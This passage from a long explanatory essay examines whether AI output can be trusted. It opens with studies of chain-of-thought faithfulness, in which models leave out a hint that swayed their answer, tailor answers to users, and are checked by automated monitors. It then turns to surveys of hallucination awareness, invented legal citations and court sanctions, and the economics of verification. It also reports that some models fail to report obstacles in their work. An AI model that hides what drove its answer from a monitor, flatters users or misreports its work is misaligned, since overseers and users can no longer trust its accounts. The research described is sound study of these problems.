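So reasoning that omits a hint may still have helped produce the answer. But if the professor's opinion led the model to choose option C, reasoning that leaves it out does not explain why the model chose C, whether one calls that reasoning false or incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. When they drew 16 responses per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% in Gemma, though it stayed below 50% in the Llama models. They take the rise as a sign that the models lacked room to mention the hint. But the chance of at least one mention grows with the number of responses whenever a mention is possible. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one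 mention would reach 89% after 16 responses, but a user normally reads only one. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra responses made little difference.

### Problems that require written steps

A stronger defense of chains of thought applies to problems that a model can't solve without them. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it outputs a token. When it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the model can build on it in the next pass. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers allow, some of the computation has to go through the text. A model doesn't need written steps to pick option C because a professor favors it. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

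METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested the argument with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use, even if it did not fully describe the computation.

Written reasoning can be useful even when it isn't faithful, because a reader can check it. If every line of a mathematical derivation is correct, the conclusion holds however the model arrived at it, and finding a wrong line reveals a problem. The text is much less useful for a fact the model recalls, such as a date of birth, because there is no step to check and writing the date out doesn't make it more reliable.

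A model's written reasoning is better evidence of what the model did than of what it didn't do. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model probably used it, but the model may also have used one it didn't mention, especially one simple enough to use without writing out any steps.

Later tests support this division between hard and easy influences but also suggest that the boundary can move. In the study by Gema and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna read the conversations and rated how far each answer was tailored to the user. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the question and answer improved its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the evidence came from a tool. A model can take the user's side without writing anything about it because this is a simple influence.

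*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on short problems, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, with no written reasoning. For many of the models, placing a fixed, irrelevant sequence of words or numbers before the answer improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. The sequence was the same for every problem, so a reader could learn nothing from it about how the model reached its answer. The gains were smaller than those from ordinary written reasoning, and some may come from changes in how the model distributes its attention. Still, models can evidently do some useful computation that a reader cannot see in their output. As models improve, they may solve without written steps some problems that used to require them, and METR's result would then apply to fewer problems.

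### What users see in products

Most of this evidence concerns the full chain of thought, which many users never see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full text and showed a summary written by a model. Google and Anthropic began showing summaries in 2025. One motive is to keep competitors from training their own models on the full text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full chain of thought.

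A summary leaves out abandoned attempts, expressions of doubt and intermediate results, which would often help a reader find a mistake. If a model considered three birthdays before settling on one, the summary may report only that the model recalled the date. The summary may also omit the one sentence that mentions a hint, or misstate what the full text contains.

The model used the full text while working towards its answer, whereas the summary only describes that text. METR's finding about problems that require written steps therefore doesn't apply to summaries. Hiding the full text also prevents outsiders from testing its faithfulness, which helps explain why the largest recent studies used open-weight models.

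Users who read only the final answer see even less. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that refer to the hint. On average, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. The search is cruder than a judge's reading, but in some models the difference is too large for that to matter:

| Model | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
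|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning by Sonnet 4's judgment, yet its answers rarely mentioned the hint.

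## What researchers, professionals and the public know about these limits

People who see only a model's final answer have to learn about its limits elsewhere, such as from news reports, warnings or experience. In most groups researchers have surveyed, a majority know that language models make mistakes, but this general awareness isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong.

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, an academic, asked Claude to summarize a research paper he had written with a colleague in 2018. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper had nothing to do with memory. It analyzed poems about environmental change that people had written in community workshops. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, explains that he caught the error only because the paper was his. The summary read well, and the precise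 figure made it more convincing.

Suppose 5 of a model's next 100 answers will be false. Someone who knows this rate but can't tell which answers are false could reject all 100 and lose 95 true ones, or accept all 100 and believe 5 false ones. Checking 20 answers at random would catch one of the five on average. Surveys mostly measure whether people have heard of hallucination, because people can't report how many false answers they failed to notice.

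### AI researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on it from summer 2024, and 475 AI researchers answered a survey. One question was whether factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The panel calls a system factual if it doesn't produce false statements. Trustworthiness also covers whether people can understand the system, how robust it is and whether it acts in line with human values.

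AAAI (2025) reports that around 60% of respondents disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. Although this question did not test their knowledge, researchers who expect a problem to last clearly know that it exists. The answers on trustworthiness are harder to interpret than those on factuality, because 59% also agreed that trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined. More than three quarters said the two topics were relevant to their own research, so these respondents may know more about them than most AI researchers do.

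The survey provides less evidence about opacity. Slightly over half of the respondents answered questions on reasoning, and 71.7% of those rated explainability and verifiability as very important. To make systems trustworthy, 70% favored research on enabling models to describe their reasoning, and 61% favored replacing neural networks with models that people can understand. These answers show what researchers want to work on, but not how much of a model's behavior they believe anyone can explain today. Most of the tests showing that a model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer came out after the survey, so support for having models describe their reasoning might be weaker now.

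### Scientists in other fields

The publisher Wiley surveys researchers about AI in a series called ExplanAItions. *Wiley study identifies emerging AI research applications* (2025) reports 4,946 responses to the first edition's main survey, in August and September 2024. The second edition, in August 2025, had 2,430 respondents. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that the share concerned about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64% between the two editions. Over the same period, the share who used AI tools rose from 57% to 84%, and the share who used them specifically for research and publication tasks from 45% to 62%.

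If the 2025 figures both cover the whole sample, at least 48% of these researchers used AI while worrying that it would give them false information (84 + 64 − 100). Measuring concern may also miss researchers who know about hallucination but have little reason to worry about it, such as those who use AI only to polish sentences.

Researchers' opinion of what AI could do also fell. In 2024 they thought it already outperformed people in over half of the uses that Wiley listed, and a year later in less than a third. Wiley attributes this to firsthand experience, which is plausible, but it surveyed a different sample each year, so some of the change could come from who answered.

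Records of what scientists do are rarer than surveys of them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise. They may also have checked some of the other answers outside ChatGPT, for example by opening the original paper or rerunning an analysis. The study comes from OpenAI and covers only people enrolled in one of its plans for researchers.

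### Programmers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, runs a large annual survey. The 2026 edition received 30,903 responses over seven weeks. One question was how much respondents trust the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 14,304 people:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
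| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Only about one programmer in fifteen trusts AI with important decisions, and most of the others trust it only under some condition. Stack Overflow's 2026 results can't be compared with those from 2025, because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow nevertheless adds up the four 2026 answers that express some trust and calls the rise from 31% to 87% a huge increase. In 2025 respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI output. ADTmag (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly.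 A programmer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could say in 2026, without changing their mind, that they trust output they can easily verify.

Programmers used AI tools despite their distrust. The share of developers using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents in 2026 used them daily.

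Programmers seem to choose tasks in which they can recognize a mistake. The most common uses were generating code in areas they already knew (67%) and debugging (61%), while only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software already serving customers. Programmers working in familiar code have some of the specific knowledge that Illingworth had about his own paper. Most programmers (93%) also said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. But a citation helps only if someone reads it, and 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than in 2025.

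Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own website, blog or email list. Programmers who now ask an AI tool instead of visiting the site are therefore less likely to be included, so the survey may understate how much programmers as a whole rely on AI. Among respondents, 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions.

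### Workers and everyday users

Two large surveys from 2025 suggest that many people use AI output without checking it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites both. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work caused by relying on it too much. In the EY AI Sentiment Index, fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI-generated content, and in Germany 27% did.

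Ryser and colleagues' own survey is one of the few to ask the same people whether they knew of hallucination, whether they had met it and what they did about it. They ran it online from December 6, 2024 to January 8, 2025, with ChatGPT as the example. Of the 192 participants, 65% lived in Germany and 29% in Switzerland. Most had jobs, and 26% were students. Five had never used a language model and skipped the remaining questions. The other 187 answered a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions:

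| Topic | Answers from 187 users |
|---|---|
| Familiar with hallucination | 82% yes |
| Had experienced it | 68% yes, 18% no, 14% unsure |
| Effect on trust | 49% unchanged, 20% slightly lower, 31% significantly lower |
| Verifies the output | 38% always, 51% depending on the situation, 11% never |

Some of the 49% may have learned about hallucination and ignored it, but others may never have trusted ChatGPT and so had no trust to lose. One participant reported having been very skeptical from the beginning. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. For many of the others, trust depended on the purpose. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter and "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

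The 31% is also hard to interpret because the questionnaire included an example of a hallucination. At least two participants seem to have learned from it that hallucination exists, and one of them wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. The survey recorded only their initial shock, so it can't show whether they later used ChatGPT differently. Among those who already knew about hallucination, one described becoming more critical over time, and another had grown suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

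The 68% figure includes only people who noticed a hallucination. Even at an error rate of a few percent, a daily user will almost certainly receive a false answer within a year, so many of those who said no had probably missed one. Of the people who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers. That method doesn't catch an invented 27% in a well-written summary. One participant in the unsure group said they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out being affected.

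Ryser and colleagues conclude that their study shows "only limited awareness of hallucinations", even though 82% of participants were familiar with them. The conclusion makes more sense if "awareness" means recognizing hallucinations in practice.

Only 11% of respondents said they never verify, but 62% didn't always verify, which is close to KPMG's 66%. The two results are compatible if KPMG's figure includes employees who sometimes skip checking as well as those who always do. People may also overstate how much they check. Some participants said they always verified ChatGPT's output and then described relying uncritically on its summaries.

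Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so their assumption that the results represent people from similar cultural backgrounds is doubtful. Such a convenience sample may overrepresent educated people who are interested in AI, so 82% could well be too high for the general population. Even with a random sample of 187 people, the margin of error on the 49% would be about 7 percentage points.

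Opacity barely appears in these findings. A few participants suggested that ChatGPT should reveal its data or make its reasoning traceable, but the main questions were about false answers. People can know that chatbots make things up and still assume that someone at the company could look up the reason.

### What developers tell the public

Executives at the leading companies have been fairly open about hallucination. BGR's *Many AI Experts Don't Trust AI Chatbots* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, found it interesting that people trust ChatGPT so much, given that it hallucinates. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cautioned people against trusting chatbots blindly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, warned against using AI in production without human oversight. In his 2025 essay, Amodei also acknowledged that developers can't see how their own models work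 inside.

BGR also describes workers who rate models' answers for AI companies. One of Google's raters advised friends and family to avoid chatbots after seeing how bad some of the training data was. Other raters complained of vague instructions, little training and unrealistic deadlines. Their accounts are evidence about working conditions and data quality, but they can't show how often a finished product is wrong.

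Developers publish more specific warnings in technical documents and launch announcements. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, and Anthropic published the experiments in which Claude left hints out of its reasoning. Readers of these documents learn what kind of error to look for.

ChatGPT displays a short, vague notice telling users that it can make mistakes. The notice was already there when Ryser and colleagues ran their survey, yet 16% of their participants recommended clear warnings about the model's uncertainty. They may have overlooked the notice or found it too weak. It can raise general awareness of errors, but it can't help users tell true answers from false ones because it accompanies both.

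### Invented references among people who know better

Yin found large numbers of nonexistent references in papers from 2025. That same year, 64% of the researchers Wiley surveyed were concerned about inaccuracies and hallucinations. Widespread concern among researchers was not enough to keep invented references out of the literature, though the count doesn't show whether the people who wrote those papers knew of the risk.

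AI researchers face related problems in their own publications. In July 2026, members of the AAAI report team and other practitioners held a public discussion on scientific integrity. AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel AI and scientific integrity* (2026) lists the discussion's topics, including duplicate papers rewritten with language models, the spread of poor-quality AI-generated research, the community's responses and new detection tools.

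In the AAAI report's chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, the web address of one reference ends in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. Someone working on the chapter, which is about false output, evidently used ChatGPT to find the source. The paper exists and the reference is correct.

Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) described a publication about AI by the consulting firm KPMG that was full of hallucinations. GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, warned at the time that invented citations were becoming more common.

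Invented references can also make later checks less reliable. Silverchair's *Five things researcher interviews taught us about AI and trust* describes a researcher whose AI tool attributed a nonexistent 2020 paper to his own supervisor. Like Illingworth, he was well placed to find out. Another participant said that when researchers search for a suspicious reference, the AI summaries above the search results increasingly present it as real. This can happen if a published paper has already cited the invented one, since search tools may then treat it as real. Silverchair sells services to publishers and relied on a set of interviews, so this is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how often. Looking for the paper itself is therefore a better check than looking for other mentions of it.

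### Awareness that is out of date

Even people who follow the research closely can have an outdated picture, because studies describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* covers 1,845 comparative evaluations published between 2023 and November 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 474 days at publication, and the other models tested were often older. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The newest model in a typical evaluation from November 2026 therefore dates from mid-2025.

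By 2026, among evaluations where a successor to the newest model tested could be identified, 97% came out after the developer had released that successor. The results may still hold for the current model, since a successor is not always better at the task, but a reader can't assume that they do.

Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. Among journal articles with usable dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, had a median model age of 218 days, compared with 504.5 for journal articles.

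*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) found a lower median of 281 days in 40 studies from July 2025 to July 2026. Iacono chose the studies by hand for variety, and 14 of them were preprints, a much larger share than in the other analysis. That probably accounts for some of the difference. Only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model, and seven identified the exact version they had tested.

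A correct statement about the models' limits can quickly become misleading. According to the AAAI report, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered less than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly as of December 2024. Later systems with web search answered over 90% correctly. Someone who remembers the old figure may distrust simple factual answers that are now usually right. Similarly, someone who knows only the failings that Queen and Zou found no longer applied may watch for the wrong errors.

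Iacono argues that some kinds of findings go out of date faster than others. Accuracy scores and rankings can change with a single new release, while findings about trust, learning and habits at work often last longer, though they too depend on the model people were using. On that view, Ryser and colleagues' survey from the winter of 2024 to 2025 is still useful evidence that people adjust their trust to what is at stake. The share of respondents who had noticed a hallucination is more likely to have changed, because it depends on how often ChatGPT made mistakes that winter and how obvious they were.

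## When checking an answer costs more than it seems to be worth

Someone who knows that a model makes mistakes can still be right to leave a particular answer unchecked. Checking takes time, most answers are true, and many of the false ones do little harm. A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of the check, p the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that the check finds the error, and L the loss that finding it would prevent. On average, checking pays if

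c < p · q · L

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5% and q is 90%. If a wrong answer would cause one hour of extra work, a check is worth doing if it takes less than 0.05 × 0.9 × 60 = 2.7 minutes. If it would cause 100 hours of extra work, the limit is 4.5 hours. The same person can therefore sensibly accept a model's notes on a routine meeting unchecked and spend a morning verifying its reading of a contract.

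The formula also implies that people should check less as models improve. If p falls to 1%, the check that was worth 4.5 hours is worth 54 minutes. Checking less is reasonable if people judge p correctly, but they often don't.

### How the calculation goes wrong

A long answer makes many claims, and each can be false. If an answer contains twenty independent claims, each with a 5% chance of error, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong.

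Suppose a lawyer's draft brief cites twenty cases, each citation has a 5% chance of being false, and checking catches 90% of false citations. Checking takes 15 minutes per case, or five hours in total, and filing one or more false citations would lose the lawyer 100 hours. Checking every citation would lower the chance of filing a false one from 64% to about 10%, saving about 55 hours on average. A lawyer who thinks of the brief as a single answer with a 5% chance of error would expect the check to save only 4.5 hours, and would skip it.

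Measured error rates for legal citations are in a similar range. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% in GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

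Another mistake is to overestimate q. Asking a model to confirm something it invented takes little effort, but may catch almost no errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated those too, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such incidents.

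Even a good check finds only some kinds of errors. Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that shows whether a cited case exists. A lawyer still has to read the case carefully to see whether it supports their point, and use a different kind of database to see whether a later court overturned it.

The result also changes if people count only their own losses. Suppose the lawyer loses 5 of the 100 hours in the example, and the client, the opposing side and the court lose the other 95. Checking then takes the lawyer five hours and saves them less than three. Skipping the check is in the lawyer's own interest, although it leaves everyone together about 50 hours worse off.

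### Effort and reward in experiments

Experiments run before chatbots were in wide use showed that people respond to how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

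When people saw only the AI's suggestions, they accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where checking an answer without the highlighting took the most effort, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Writing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because people still had to trace it on the maze. In another version, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance.

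These results fit the formula, since people checked more carefully when c fell or when they had more to gain. But every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly crossed a wall, so the explanation always exposed the error. A chatbot's written reasoning may not expose an error, because it can leave out what led to the answer and still read well.

More recent work suggests that many people don't weigh each answer separately. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some still accepted false answers. Some participants always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on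 the answer itself.

Participants earned £0.10 per question answered, so a wrong answer seems to have cost them nothing. By the formula, skipping the check was therefore reasonable, even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Real stakes might have led to more checking, but probably not by everyone. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School in which participants received cash for correct answers and feedback after each item. Both reduced deference to faulty AI without eliminating it.

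### Invented cases in court

Court filings are the best public record of unchecked answers outside the laboratory, because the opposing side has a reason to look for errors and judges respond in writing. In April 2025, Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

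The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on October 12, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

The number of new decisions seemed to be growing exponentially until fall 2025. Charlotin told Scientific American that it had leveled off by mid-2026 at around 350 to 400 a quarter. Robert's figures for 2026 are 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure will rise because the quarter was unfinished and because some decisions enter the database late. Of the 150 entries added between October 10 and Robert's article, at least 33 must date from earlier quarters. A decline is likely, but its size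 is uncertain.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, expects the errors that remain in briefs to become subtler, such as citing a real case for more than the court decided. These errors are harder to spot, and lawyers made them long before chatbots. If Garner is right, the number of decisions could fall faster than the number of errors.

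Some lawyers repeated the mistake after a court caught it. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then did it again at the end of the next sentence. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for a US campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. But repetition seems uncommon. Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found five lawyers who appeared in more than one.

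These lawyers are better evidence than most others in the database that people rely on AI tools they know can invent cases. Several of the others caught in 2025 told the court they had not known this, but a lawyer who has just apologized for citing invented cases can't say that. Saving time is also a weak excuse for citing an invented case, since looking up whether a case exists is quick. By the illustrative figures, even an error that would waste only one hour justifies a check of almost three minutes.

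### What sanctions change

A penalty moves part of the loss onto the person who could have checked. In the *Mata* case, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. An Oregon case led to sanctions and costs of about $110,000. Other recent penalties have gone beyond money:

- A New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and later ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
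- A federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, after finding fictitious citations in three filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* adds that the attorney must pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

Most penalties are much smaller than the ones that make the news. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers and a professional sanction in 116. The median dollar figure was $3,000. In the example of the twenty citations, the five-hour check is worth the lawyer's time only if the loss from filing a false citation would exceed about nine hours of work. At an assumed $300 an hour, a $3,000 fine equals ten hours, so the check would be barely worthwhile even if courts caught every false citation.

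Damage to a lawyer's reputation can be worse than the fine. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that a lawyer's credibility is ruined, although some lawyers still win their cases because they were right on the merits. Garner compares sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only while they keep catching people.

Others still bear much of the loss. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that when filers don't verify their citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. The stakes can be higher for clients. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose filing in a client's appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

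### What the court cases can't show

The database omits lawyers who remove an invented case from a draft, lawyers who skip the check but happen to have no false citations, and lawyers whose false citations nobody notices. It therefore can't show what share of lawyers check AI output, or how often checking prevents an error. Garner knows of no bar survey that tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

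*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares the US entries with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and finds about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. This rate is of very little use for estimating the risk of filing an AI-written brief unchecked, because the case total includes cases in which nobody used AI and the entries cover only errors that a court discussed.

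Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before chatbots. The researchers stress that hallucinations are remarkably hard to tell from human error at this scale, so ordinary mistakes could hide a real increase. Still, their result suggests that invented cases remain a small share of all citations, and that lawyers were skipping checks long before they had AI.

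### Deadlines and pressure at work

A deadline makes it harder to spare time for checking, because other work is also due. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, an Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline. He had asked a paralegal to draft the brief and said he had no time to review it carefully. A South Carolina lawyer admitted to rushing and to having a naive understanding of the technology. Others blamed pressure from their firms and the wider profession to get more done and handle more cases.

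Most often, though, the lawyers blamed their assistants. A person who signs work they delegated may not see the risk. A Texas lawyer who said he never used AI had filed a draft without knowing that his law clerk had used AI on it. Someone in that position judges p by a colleague's past work, which may have been reliable.

These lawyers were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them, so they had good reason to emphasize pressure rather than carelessness. A controlled study offers some support for their account. Boston University researchers had students work with ChatGPT under time limits meant to mimic real deadlines, and Scientific American reports that some participants said the limits made them verify its answers less often.

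Pressure from an employer can't explain most of the court cases. Of the 129 law firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample, half were lawyers practicing alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. A lawyer practicing alone has no employer to insist on AI, but may have a heavy caseload and nobody to check citations. Small practices are common in the US, so their large share of the sample doesn't prove they are more careless than big firms.

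The way lawyers charge may add to the pressure to skip checks. Under hourly billing, a lawyer can charge the client for time spent checking. The legal journalist Joe Patrice expects AI to push firms towards charging per item, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Lawyers would then earn nothing extra for checking, which would make it more tempting to accept a model's first draft.

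Many people who represent themselves in court can't afford a lawyer or a subscription to a commercial legal database, so checking costs them more, and their alternative to AI may be no legal help at all. Relying on a chatbot may be their best option, even if it is risky.

### When a computer can do the checking

In mathematics, checking an answer can be thorough and take little effort. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science assumed. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

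For such a proof, c is small and q is close to 1, so checking is worthwhile even if p is low. The model's opacity also matters much less, because the program accepts or rejects the proof based only on the proof itself. A mathematician doesn't have to know how the model found the argument or whether its written reasoning was faithful. The program's acceptance of a proof is stronger evidence than software passing its tests, since tests cover only some of the situations the software may encounter. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the hypothesis, but they can do that without following the whole proof.

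Software can only partly check legal citations. A database can confirm that a case exists, but someone has to read the case and judge whether it supports an argument. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether AI could do this by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs and adding examples of false statements about real cases. GPT-5, working with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, each of which would require someone to read a case. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to check their warnings, whereas Lean either accepts or rejects a proof.

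## Why people misjudge which answers to trust

Whether an answer is worth checking depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong, and users often have little to judge this by except the answer itself. Its wording, its length, any reasoning that comes with it, and whether they like the conclusion all affect their judgment. In experiments, people are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It is harder to establish whether they rely on models too much overall, because most of the experiments deliberately made about half the advice wrong.

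*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Someone on a deadline may distrust a model and still use its answer because they have no time for anything else. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so an experiment has to measure both.

### Adopting the model's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when they use a calculator.

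The experiments used seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants with access to the model consulted it on just over half of the problems. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the model was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

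Participants who consulted the model followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the model's influence, because people often come up with the same wrong answers on their own. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without the model to 31.5% when it gave wrong answers, is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the model also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the model's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

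In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, but still followed more than half. Because the pay and feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the benefit probably came from trying harder in general, since accuracy on a problem answered without AI also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%.

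Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow them. AI advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate.

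### Fluent wording and longer explanations

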